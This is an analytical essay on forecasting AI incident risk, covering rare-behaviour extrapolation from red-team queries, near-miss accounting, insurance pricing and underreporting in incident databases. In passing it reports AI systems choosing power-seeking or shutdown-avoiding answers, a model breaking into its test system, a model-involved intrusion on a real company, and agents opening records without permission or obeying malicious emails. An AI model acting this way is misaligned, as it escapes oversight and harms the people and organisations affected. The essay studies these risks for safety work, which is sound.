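In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from the same queries. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that produced a safe answer once might produce a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. They call the chance that any one attempt produces a harmful answer the query's *elicitation probability*. They can estimate it by sampling many answers, or calculate the chance of one specific harmful answer directly from the model.

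Most of the danger usually comes from a few queries with unusually high elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues predict how high these will be using *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Many different distributions have similar tails, so the highest values in a small sample can indicate what a much larger one will contain. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. Their method assumes that

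−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k),

where C and k are constants that they fit to the ten riskiest test queries.

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability (the chance that it produces a harmful answer) above one in a million (10⁻⁶), and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The size of the exponent shrank by a third, from 6 to 4, when the number of queries grew tenfold. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase, one query in 10,000 will exceed 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 will exceed 1.7%. The developer can then predict that some users will find much more reliable ways to get a harmful answer, even though the test queries almost never produced one.

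The total risk also depends on ordinary queries, even though each is very unlikely to produce a harmful answer. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method using 100,000 AI-written queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all requesting instructions for making the substance. For each forecast, the researchers used between 100 and 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but some were very far off, and the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the test queries instead of just the riskiest, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated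 the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

The advantage was larger for predicting how many queries would exceed a given danger level. With 1,000 test queries, the predictions were off by a factor of about 6 on average, compared with about 11,000 for the simpler method. Jones and colleagues also tested whether models given different roles, such as health assistant, would choose answers that involved seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Predictions of how often this happened were off by a factor of about 11 on average.

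These results are impressive for predictions of behavior that hadn't appeared in the tests. But Jones and colleagues assumed the test queries came from the same population as the later ones. Real attackers change their queries when old ones fail, and users find new uses for a model. The simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the tests, while companies process billions of queries a day. The power-seeking tests used multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect how an agent behaves over several hours of work. An agent's developer would also have to repeat long runs many times to estimate each elicitation probability.

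### Checking predictions after release

Developers could test such estimates by publishing a predicted rate before release and the observed rate afterwards. Verbal ratings can't be tested this way. On July 24, 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated the company's view that Claude Fable 5 posed "very low" alignment risk, meaning risk from a model acting against its developers' intentions. Six days later Anthropic disclosed its first three break-ins. By September 1 it rated the risk of catastrophic harm as "low", and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in security tests. The break-ins weren't catastrophes, so they don't prove the earlier rating wrong, and no plausible result short of a catastrophe could have.

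Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the problem into parts much as a probabilistic risk assessment does, making separate claims about hidden capabilities, misaligned models and safeguards. It states its main claims in words. For example, severe misalignment that is unknown and pervasive is "very unlikely", and safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a resulting catastrophe. If these phrases mean 1% and 60%, the combined risk is 0.4%. If they mean 5% and 55%, it is 2.3%.

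The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then assigns risk categories by "vibes", though usually with good results. On biological risk, thezvi wants the company to say what test result would have moved a model into the next category. This is a fair request, and stating the threshold before testing would also make an unwelcome result harder to explain away.

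### Near misses as fractions of an accident

Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Accident Sequence Precursor program has estimated how close each serious malfunction at a nuclear plant came to damaging the reactor core. Analysts enter the malfunction into a risk model of the plant. They treat whatever failed as certain to fail, but keep the usual failure probabilities for the safeguards that worked. The result is the probability of core damage given what went wrong. An event counts as a *precursor* if this probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

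Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply and its backup generators start. If the generators fail in 1% of such cases, and 10% of those failures lead to core damage, the event counts as 0.001 of an accident. Adding up these fractions over many plants gives an estimated accident rate even if no accident has occurred.

A hospital group could do the same for its agents. Suppose that in 1,000 agent-years there were no leaks, but agents opened records without permission ten times, and the filter blocked three attempts to send records out. If 1% of the unauthorized openings and 10% of the blocked attempts would normally have ended in a leak, they count as 0.1 and 0.3 leaks, so the estimated rate is 0.4 leaks per 1,000 agent-years. This estimate serves the same purpose as the virtual event in a counting rule, but it comes from thirteen real cases that the hospital group can examine. The group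 would also notice a change in the rate of these cases long before it had enough leaks to detect a change in the leak rate.

The estimate is only as accurate as the fractions it uses. Mills reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic model behavior, most of which are not known to have caused real harm. If there are 30,000 cases and each had a one in a million chance of causing a serious incident, the expected number of serious incidents is 0.03. If the chance was one in a thousand, the expected number is 30. Many of the cases also come from tests in which the companies tried to provoke bad behavior, so the number of cases is weak evidence about ordinary use.

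Assigning a fraction to an AI incident is harder than assigning one to a reactor malfunction because the last safeguard is sometimes the model itself. For example, Opus 5.5 crossed a boundary and then stopped without any filter or alarm holding it back. An analyst would have to know how often the model fails to stop, and that rate can change with the next release.

Near misses also have to be reported before they can be counted. In September 2026, OpenAI began introducing an internal process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Such a process will increase the number of recorded near misses even if the models don't change, so a rise in the first year is not by itself evidence of growing danger.

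### What a system can do and what it will do

The day after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, argued that the models' ability to carry it out was unsurprising. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had found that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 could consistently take over simulated company networks, which it estimated would take human experts several working days. The security firm Irregular had found that GPT-5.6 Sol could discover new vulnerabilities in widely used software and mobile devices. On Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol were far above the previous trend.

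The argument is convincing, even though Epoch AI made it after the event, because it draws on several independent tests. But it concerns the model's capability, and Epoch AI treats the model's choice to attack a real company as a separate matter. Epoch AI also concedes that the exact details would have been hard to predict.

To predict whether an incident will occur, a forecaster also needs to know how often a model gets the opportunity and how often it acts on it. Suppose that AI companies carry out 200,000 security test runs in a year with models that are certainly capable of such an attack. The chance of at least one real intrusion that year is 86% if one run in 100,000 leads to one, but 2% if one in ten million does. Forecasters can't use better scores on hacking benchmarks to determine which rate is closer to the truth, because the benchmarks measure skill and not the tendency to use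 it without permission.

Near misses provide some evidence of that tendency. Epoch AI describes a case in which the UK institute accidentally gave a model an impossible security challenge. The model tried to get into the system running the test and set off an alert. Developers can also test for this behavior deliberately. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the company's tests now include impossible tasks and scenarios modeled on real incidents.

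Opportunity is harder to predict. Mills reports that some people at OpenAI regard the Hugging Face intrusion as a one-off, partly because the company was testing an unreleased model in an unusual way. They expect better controls to make future incidents less severe. Other executives and researchers doubt that companies can prevent all such behavior. The two groups can agree about what the models can do and still give very different probabilities for the next intrusion.

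Capability is a better guide to deliberate misuse, because criminals already intend harm and need only a capable model. Epoch AI cites estimates that GLM 5.2, a model anyone can download, had hacking abilities between those of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which Anthropic had released four to seven months earlier. A forecaster could use such a lag to estimate when criminals will have unrestricted access to the abilities of today's best models, and count exposure from that date. Epoch AI cautions that the latest models' jump above the trend makes it hard to know whether the lag will stay the same.

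## The case against giving a single probability

Counting rules, borrowed rates, fitted trends and causal models all produce a number, even when little evidence supports it. Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction within fifty years differed more than a thousandfold depending on the reference class. Some critics conclude that forecasters should report only a range in such cases, or that governments should ignore the numbers.

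### Three ways to convince a skeptic

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that if a government restricts people's freedom because of a probability, for instance by banning the open release of AI models, it must be able to justify that probability to people who doubt it. They see only three ways for a forecaster to provide that justification.

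The forecaster can reason from past cases (induction). This works for car insurance, where choosing different past data might change the estimate by 20%. For human extinction from AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

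The forecaster can also reason from a theory (deduction). Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to end civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from the relationship between size and frequency. No comparable theory exists for technological progress and how people will govern it.

Finally, the forecaster can offer a personal judgment and point to a good track record. In a 2022 tournament on existential risks, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among experienced forecasters, after months of trying to persuade each other. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to such a different question, and that a track record can't show whether someone exaggerates very small risks.

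They support the last point with a thought experiment. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never reports less than 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic score, or about a trillion with a score based on squared errors, to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster scores better.

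These numbers are so large because the two forecasters predict different events, so luck affects their scores far more than the small difference in skill does. If they predicted the same events, their scores would differ only for events with a true chance below 1%. By my calculation, roughly 100,000 forecasts would then be enough under either score, including about 1,000 for such rare events. Nobody could collect those forecasts for extinction, but an insurer with thousands of similar policies could.

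### How far the argument reaches

Narayanan and Kapoor call the lack of a reference class "a matter of degree, not kind". They accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark scores and economic effects, because forecasters can build a relevant track record. They also think forecasts of existential risk may help companies, which don't have to justify their decisions to the public as governments do.

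One way to judge how far the argument against a single probability applies to a type of AI incident is to see how much the estimate changes with the reference class and the definition. The argument has little force against a forecast of AI-enabled fraud, because databases record over a hundred cases a year and last year's count is a reasonable starting point for next year's. Estimates of the chance that AI kills at least 50 people in one event in 2027 ranged from 0% to 25%, depending on the prior and on whether the Boeing crashes count, so the argument is much stronger against giving a precise probability of mass deaths.

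A leak by a hospital's AI agent falls in between. Reference classes gave probabilities from 0% to 10%, but the hospital can test how often the agent obeys malicious emails and how often its filter fails. A skeptic can check these tests, even though they don't provide a complete theory.

### Keeping a set of priors

A forecaster who can't justify one prior can keep several, an approach called *imprecise probability*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set of priors to a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion. The forecaster updates each prior on the same evidence and reports the lowest and highest resulting probabilities.

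Suppose a hospital group has watched its agents for three years, and its committee can't agree on the number of virtual events, a, to add to the record. Members' choices range from 0.1 to 1. With S real incidents, the expected number per year is (S + a)/3, and the chance of at least one next year is 1 − (3/4)^(S+a), as before.

| Incidents in three years | Expected number per year | Chance of at least one next year |
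|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 to 0.33 | 2.8% to 25% |
| 1 | 0.37 to 0.67 | 27% to 44% |
| 3 | 1.03 to 1.33 | 59% to 68% |
| 10 | 3.37 to 3.67 | 95% to 96% |

With no incidents, the highest probability is about nine times the lowest. A single incident cuts that ratio to 1.6, and after ten incidents the choice of prior hardly matters. More years without an incident don't shrink the ratio in the same way. After 30 years without one, both probabilities would be much lower, at 0.3% and 3.2%, but the highest would still be about ten times the lowest.

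The forecaster still has to decide which priors to include, because including all of them is useless. *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2007) cites a proof by the statistician Peter Walley that a completely ignorant forecaster can only give a range of 0% to 100% for any uncertain event. Evidence can't narrow that range, because a committee member who starts out certain stays certain. The hospital group must therefore exclude some priors, and a skeptic can dispute its choice.

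Engineers often set the limits using borrowed rates. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (Troffaes, Walter and Kelly, 2013) gives an invented but realistic example of two power lines. The engineers take a range of 0.175 to 0.525 failures per line per year from national statistics and give this prior the weight of three years of data. They then observe 14 failures in 24 line-years, so the new range runs from (14 + 3 × 0.175)/27 to (14 + 3 × 0.525)/27, or 0.54 to 0.58.

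This range is suspiciously narrow, since the observed rate of 0.58 was higher than anything the engineers had thought plausible. They could also vary the weight of the prior, say from one to ten years, which gives a range of 0.46 to 0.58. I think forecasters who borrow a rate for AI from an older technology should also vary the weight they give it, so that the range stays wide enough to show if the borrowed rate is wrong.

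### Deciding with a range

Suppose the hospital group has had no leaks and rounds its range for the yearly chance of a leak to 3–25%. A leak would cost $2 million, and there is at most one a year. A full safeguard costs $200,000 a year and prevents every leak, while a partial one costs $40,000 a year and halves the chance. The table gives the average yearly cost of each option, including the cost of leaks.

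| Choice | If the chance is 3% | If the chance is 25% | Largest excess over the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | $60,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 |
| Partial safeguard | $70,000 | $290,000 | $90,000 |
| Full safeguard | $200,000 | $200,000 | $140,000 |

The group could act on the upper end of the range and buy the full safeguard. This protects it if the pessimists are right, but it lets the most pessimistic member make the decision. A vendor of safeguards could raise the upper end to 44% just by persuading the group to include a prior with two virtual events. A regulator who followed this rule for every imaginable disaster would also run out of money, and precautions can be dangerous themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, believe that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk.

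The partial safeguard does tolerably well across the range, since it never costs over $90,000 more than the best choice. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly advise governments to adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. A reader of their essay replied that the risk could also be high, so policies should help in that case too. I agree, because a compromise can be a serious mistake when the stakes are large. If a leak cost $20 million, the full safeguard would be the cheapest choice at both 3% and 25%, so the group wouldn't need to narrow the range.

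The group could instead pay for more information before it decides. Compared with buying the partial safeguard, knowing the true chance would save $10,000 if it is 3% and $90,000 if it is 25%, so the group shouldn't pay more than $90,000 for that information. Waiting is a poor way to learn, because another year without a leak would only lower the range to between 2.2% and 20%. It would take six more such years for the upper end to fall to 10%, where the full safeguard costs as much as the leaks it prevents, and by then the vendor will have replaced the agent.

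Tests are faster, but their results can widen the range. Suppose the group is confident there is a 10% chance that its agent has a dangerous flaw. It pays for an audit that catches 90% of flaws but raises false alarms at an unknown rate between 1% and 50%. If the audit raises an alarm, the chance of a flaw is anywhere from 17% to 91%. Philosophers call this widening *dilation*. The group should still take the alarm seriously, but it would have learned more from an audit with a known false-alarm rate.

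### Whether refusing a number implies one

Supporters of single probabilities reply that people who decline to state a number still act as if they had one. If the full safeguard were the only one available, a hospital that chose not to buy it would be acting as if the chance of a leak were below 10%.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this reply by distinguishing being undecided from being indifferent. A $1,000 discount would settle the matter if the hospital thought both options were exactly equally good, but it changes nothing if the hospital is undecided because the chance could be anywhere from 3% to 25%. The undecided hospital's eventual choice therefore doesn't reveal a precise belief. Still, I think it is useful to work out the threshold a choice implies, because a hospital that refuses one safeguard worth buying at 10% and buys another that makes sense only above 20%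 should be able to explain the difference.

People who use ranges can also turn down a sure gain. In an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, someone is offered two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One wins $15 on tails and loses $10 on heads, and the other reverses those payoffs. A cautious person might refuse each bet because it could have a negative expected value, yet taking both guarantees a $5 gain. An insurer could make the same mistake by separately rejecting two policies whose losses offset each other. Considering the choices together avoids this mistake, and some decision rules for imprecise probabilities forbid refusing both bets.

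The other common reply is that people can score a single number against what happens. If a forecaster gives each of 100 hospital groups a 5% chance of a leak and 20 of them have one, the forecast was clearly bad. But 20 leaks are consistent with a range of 3% to 25%, and no result could count against a range of 0% to 100%. For incidents common enough to score, I think forecasters should publish a best estimate along with the range. People can then check the estimate and see from the range how much it depends on the prior.

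### How insurers price a risk without a loss record

Insurers have to set a price or refuse coverage, so their behavior is a practical test of how much anyone can do with thin evidence.

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue that records of AI losses will always lag behind the technology. They propose basing premiums on the likely cost of an incident, its probability and the amount of AI use, with adjustments for the system, the industry and the risk of many claims at once. Insurers would estimate the probability from tests under realistic conditions until better loss data exist, and would use deliberate attacks on the system to learn how bad a loss could be. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which certifies AI agents and so has an interest in such tests.

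For the hospital group's $2 million leak, an annual chance of 3% to 25% means an average loss between $60,000 and $500,000 a year. The insurer can add a *loading*, an extra charge for not knowing where in the range the risk lies, and ask for $300,000. But hospitals with good reason to think their risk is near 3% will then decline the policy. Those that remain may have a risk near 25%, and the insurer would lose an average of $200,000 a year on each of them.

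A cap on the payout reduces the cost of being wrong. If the policy pays at most $500,000, the insurer's average loss is between $15,000 and $125,000. The gap between the best and worst cases shrinks from $440,000 to $110,000, even though the insurer knows no more about the probability. The hospital has to bear the other $1.5 million of any leak.

Insurers exclude some losses that could hit many customers at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 5% chance of a claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, it will have about 50 a year and rarely more than 70. If all the customers use the same AI model and their claims can only come all at once, the average is still 50, but there is a 5% chance of 1,000 claims, which could bankrupt the insurer. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could absorb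 a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but he was concerned about a failure in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding such failures for now, since three companies supply over 80% of the market for business access to these models.

Short policies let insurers change the price before their estimate is badly out of date. Trout and colleagues want frequent tests, such as every quarter, with higher premiums or no renewal for customers who don't fix the problems found. Customers therefore risk losing cover when they most need it. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism, which held up major construction projects until the government stepped in.

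These methods work with a rough probability because they limit the insurer's loss if that probability is wrong. Trout and colleagues also point out that nuclear insurers' pricing was remarkably accurate by the 1970s, despite very little data. That is encouraging, but AI systems, unlike reactors, lack components with known failure rates.

### Who covered and excluded AI in 2025 and 2026

Most insurers neither priced AI risk nor excluded it. Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk covered by insurance is in policies that don't mention AI, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. If insurers don't adjust the premium for AI under this "silent" cover, they are in effect assuming that AI adds no risk, which few underwriters would defend. Evan Greenberg, the head of the insurer Chubb, said in October 2026 that casualty underwriting had not yet taken AI liability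 into account. Greenberg expected a mix of exclusions and separate AI cover, as Hemenway (2026) reports in *Chubb CEO Greenberg*.

In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* reports that the broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third excludes only physical harm from products and completed work. WR Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own exclusions. WR Berkley's proposed wording would bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

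An insurer may file an exclusion and never use it. AIG asked regulators for permission to use exclusions but told them it had "no plans to implement" them, according to AI Central. AIG and Chubb can also use Verisk's forms if they choose. A lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) expected rapid adoption but said nobody yet knew what each insurer would do. Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's forms, argued that without exclusions some underwriters might refuse to insure a business at all.

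The insurance broker Marsh opposes broad AI exclusions. Its chief executive warned of "real confusion and uncertainty", as Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. Marsh also told insurers that if they imposed such exclusions, it would advise clients to look elsewhere.

A few companies sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re insures against errors by AI models, with limits of up to $50 million. Armilla tests a model before insuring it and declines anything related to medical diagnostics or mental health, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026). Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, both linked to the Lloyd's of London market, also specialize in AI. Testudo's chief executive said the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover but nobody offers it, according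 to a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times.

Insurers are willing to price moderate AI losses when they can test the system and cap the payout, which counts against extending Narayanan and Kapoor's argument to every AI incident. The lack of billion-dollar policies is weaker evidence for their argument than it seems, because even an insurer that knew the exact probability of a huge loss might refuse to cover it if a single claim could bankrupt the company.

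## Whether recorded incidents track the true rate

An insurer eventually hears about most of the losses it covers, because customers file claims to get paid. Nobody has as strong a reason to report an AI incident to a public database. Counting rules, pooled rates and fitted trends all start from recorded incidents, so missing incidents distort all three.

### One count, three causes

The dispute comes down to one line of arithmetic:

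recorded incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × reporting probability.

The *reporting probability* is the chance that someone notices and records an incident that happened. Suppose people give a kind of AI agent a million tasks in one year and four million in the next.

| | Year one | Year two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1 million | 4 million | × 4 |
| Incidents per million tasks | 100 | 50 | × 0.5 |
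| Actual incidents | 100 | 200 | × 2 |
| Reporting probability | 10% | 15% | × 1.5 |
| Recorded incidents | 10 | 30 | × 3 |

The record triples even though each task has become half as risky. An insurer that charges per task should halve its price, and a regulator that investigates every incident needs twice the staff, but neither could work this out from the record alone.

A constant reporting probability would cause less error than a changing one, because it cancels when a forecaster compares one year with another. Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to totals partly for this reason. But it doesn't cancel when the forecaster estimates the chance of an incident. For a hospital group with three years of clean records, the counting rule with one virtual event gave a 25% chance of a leak next year. If staff would notice only one leak in five, those three years count as only 0.6 years of full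 observation, and the chance is 1 − 0.6/1.6, or 63%. The upper limit from the rule of three rises from one leak per year to five. The chance of a recorded leak next year is still 25%, so a forecast should specify whether it covers all leaks or only recorded ones.

Underreporting matters less for disasters. Journalists are very unlikely to miss an event that kills 50 people, although they might miss that AI contributed to it. Mengesha and colleagues note that databases built from news favor sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow and diffuse harm. The record is therefore probably most complete for the severe incidents that are too rare to give a reliable rate.

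### What editors look for

The reporting probability also depends on where database editors look. Atherton classifies 25 of the 148 entries that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026 as political or civic influence operations. Going by their titles, 14 of the 25 concern Kosovo. This cluster reflects Atherton's search of local coverage, and Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

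One person found more than a dozen incidents in the small country of Kosovo that foreign media had mostly ignored, so the database's usual coverage of the country must have been poor. Similar searches in a random sample of countries would show how much the database normally misses.

Readers often ignore such warnings. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* recounts that an earlier roundup called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale.

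### Self-driving cars in California

Companies that test self-driving cars on California's public roads must report every collision to the state within ten days and their autonomous mileage once a year. These reports can be used to check a news-based record against something close to the true rate. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* makes this comparison with 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated July 2014 to February 2025.

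Since January 2019, the database has had zero to four such incidents a month, while California has had up to 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the two monthly series is 0.123, where 1 means they move together perfectly. Shifting one series by up to six months raises the correlation to 0.199 at most, so slow news coverage doesn't explain the mismatch.

The researchers also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion". They borrowed the idea from public health agencies, which used phases to guide COVID-19 decisions when case counts were incomplete. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Here it is (15.3 − 9.7)/(100 − 9.7), or 0.06.

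These results look worse for the database than they are. It had no incidents in 54% of the months, which puts those months in a phase that California's series never enters. In the remaining months, the phases matched about a third of the time. (The study counts 85 months of overlap, but January 2019 to February 2025 is 74.)

Small counts also weaken a correlation. Suppose California averaged ten collisions a month, with a standard deviation of five, and the database picked up a random 6% of them. The correlation would be only about 0.37. With 74 months of data, a measured correlation of 0.123 is consistent with a true correlation between about −0.11 and 0.34. The 0.37 expected from random sampling is just above that range, so random sampling looks only somewhat unlikely.

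The two series also count different things. The 75 incidents include one about the navigation app Waze during a wildfire and another about Tesla's claims for its driver assistance, neither of which is a self-driving collision in California. The comparison is good evidence against reading the database month by month, but weaker evidence about whether the database would reveal a large change over several years.

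Recorded incidents most clearly failed to track the true rate after the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023. One of its cars had struck and dragged a pedestrian. In California's data, Cruise's collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Incidents in the database rose slightly over the next six months because news coverage surged, although the rise was not statistically significant. A forecaster who relied on the database could have raised their estimate just as one of the two main sources of collisions disappeared.

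Companies reported 23.4 million autonomous miles in California between December 2020 and November 2024, and the database has 39 incidents from that period, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly number of incidents stayed roughly flat while the rate per million miles fell by 0.023 a month. Over four years, that adds up to a drop of 1.1, which is large compared with the average of 1.67. But the p-value is 0.274, so a trend this strong would appear more than a quarter of the time even if the rate had never changed. The incidents come from several states but the miles only from California, so if driving grew faster elsewhere, the true decline was steeper.

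The researchers conclude that experts should interpret the counts rather than rely on a formula. To show how, they read the incident reports and picked three turning points: Waymo's first California incident in February 2016, Cruise's expansion by June 2022, and Cruise's exit in October 2023. The choices are sensible, but the researchers had also analyzed California's data, so this wasn't a blind test. They acknowledge that these events reflect changes in how much the companies were driving rather than how safely they drove.

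### Deepfakes, where nobody counts the users

No law requires anyone to report deepfakes to a central register, and nobody knows how many people create them. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* covers 296 deepfake incidents between March 2017 and September 2025. It measures exposure by stars, the bookmarks that users of the code-sharing site GitHub give to projects they like. It adds up the stars for eight face-swapping and voice-cloning tools, halving each star's weight every 24 months.

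They then fitted a negative binomial regression to the monthly counts, using this exposure, a smooth trend over time and worldwide Google searches for "deepfake". They looked for dates when the part of the counts that the model left unexplained shifted to a new level. It rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. The raw counts did not rise sharply until 2023, so a reliable correction of this kind could have given a year's warning.

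The March 2022 date for the break isn't that reliable. When the researchers varied how fast stars lose their weight, the main break fell in February 2022 or September 2021. When they divided the series more finely, risk didn't rise clearly above its long-run average until January 2023. The study links the March 2022 break to the release of tools such as Roop, but according to the appendix, Roop set off a surge in 2023. The regression also removed a smooth trend before the researchers searched for breaks, so March 2022 is when incidents began to exceed a fitted curve, which doesn't show that deepfake tools became more dangerous per use.

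Stars are a weak measure of exposure. A star shows that someone liked a project, but not whether they ran it, how often, or for what purpose. The total also excludes commercial deepfake apps. This matters most in the last eight months of the data, when incidents averaged 13.2 a month, up from 6.7 over the previous two years. The adjusted risk fell back to about its long-run average, but only because the star index had grown so much. If actual use grew more slowly than the stars, the risk per use may have gone up, a question the researchers leave open.

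Adjusted series can also make tiny counts look informative. The study finds that risk fell sharply after TikTok updated its deepfake policy in August 2020, with a p-value of 0.002. But it compares only the three months before the update with the three months after. The database recorded about 0.3 deepfake incidents a month at the time, so each period contains about one incident.

### Corrections and the data they need

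The easiest correction is for reporting delay. If news media report 60% of incidents within two months, a forecaster can divide the count for incidents from two months ago by 0.6, so 12 recorded incidents become 20. Statisticians call this *nowcasting*. For deepfakes since 2021, about 98% of reports appeared within four months, and the researchers multiplied the most recent month's count by up to five. This also multiplies the noise, so two recorded incidents become ten when the underlying number could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 36.

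Forecasters have the dates they need for this correction, but it involves two delays. For self-driving cars, the first delay, from incident to report, averaged 170 days. The fitted distribution has a median of about 17 days, so a few very late reports account for most of that average. The second delay is the time editors take to add the entry to the database, which is sometimes years. Forecasters can measure it from old copies of the database, as Elbashir and colleagues proposed. Correcting for delays does not recover incidents that nobody reports.

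Dividing by exposure requires data on use, which for most kinds of AI harm either don't exist or aren't public, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Analysts can sometimes combine partial sources, such as using census figures and a survey of how many people receive scam calls to roughly estimate how many are exposed to voice-cloning fraud. California's mileage reports for self-driving cars are much better, but few other AI systems have comparable data.

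Data on media attention are plentiful but hard to interpret. In the deepfake regression, a one-standard-deviation increase in search interest was associated with 88% more recorded incidents, although the p-value was 0.121. Attention makes journalists look harder for incidents, but incidents also attract attention, as the Taylor Swift deepfakes did in January 2024. Removing the part of the incident count that correlates with search interest therefore also removes some real incidents.

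The unreported share is the hardest to estimate. The recorded count is a minimum for the true count, and comparing two overlapping lists can raise that minimum. Suppose one database has 100 incidents and another has 80, with 40 in both. The second contains 40% of the incidents in the first, so if it also contains 40% of all incidents, there were 200 in total, and 60 are in neither database. This assumes that the lists are independent. AI databases rely on much the same news, so an incident missing from one is probably missing from the other, and the true total is likely to be above 200. Setting an upper limit would require looking for incidents without relying on reports, which hardly anyone does.

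Mengesha and colleagues account for the remaining uncertainty by asking how far off each estimate might be. In the AI agent example, suppose the 95% confidence range for each year's number of tasks and number of actual incidents extends a factor of two in either direction. The best estimate is still that the rate per task halved, but there is a 16% chance that it didn't fall at all. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when an expert's plausible range covers more than a factor of 100.

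### Incidents relative to use

Trout and colleagues tried to measure the trend in incidents per use across generative AI. Their incident index combines the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and figures from OpenAI and Anthropic on harmful content and banned accounts. Their use index combines the number of ChatGPT and Gemini users, messages sent, text processed, and business spending. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents rose 3.8-fold and use rose 19-fold, so the ratio of incidents to use fell by about 80%.

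The ratio is the true incident rate per use multiplied by the probability that an incident is reported. It fell in 44 of the 45 versions that Trout and colleagues made by dropping one or two data series, so the result doesn't depend on a single source. But most of the sources could still share a bias. If an incident was one-fifth as likely to enter these sources in 2025 as in 2023, reporting alone would explain the whole decline. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting is growing as AI failures become too routine to make the news.

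Other biases affect the apparent size of the decline. The companies' figures include harm they prevented and rise when detection improves, which makes the decline look too small. But reasoning models process far more text for the same task, and Google's totals include the AI built into ordinary searches. Both exaggerate the growth in use, which makes the decline look too large.

A comparison within one company avoids some of these problems. OpenAI's moderation figures rose 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025, while ChatGPT messages rose 5.8-fold. The ratio of the two fell by only 12%, compared with an average of 56% a year for the full index. OpenAI may have become better at finding violations, so this could understate the improvement. Incidents per use have probably fallen, but three yearly data points with biases in both directions are too little evidence for an insurer to cut its premiums by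 80%.

The OECD reports that AI incidents in its monitor seem to be getting more media attention but have declined as a share of all AI news. The volume of AI news is a rough measure of AI use, but dividing by it at least adjusts for the general growth in AI coverage.

### A near-doubling in one month

The Loss of Control Observatory collects cases in which AI systems escape their users' control, lie or ignore instructions. The Centre for Long Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs it with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. The observatory recorded over 300 cases in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June, according to the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

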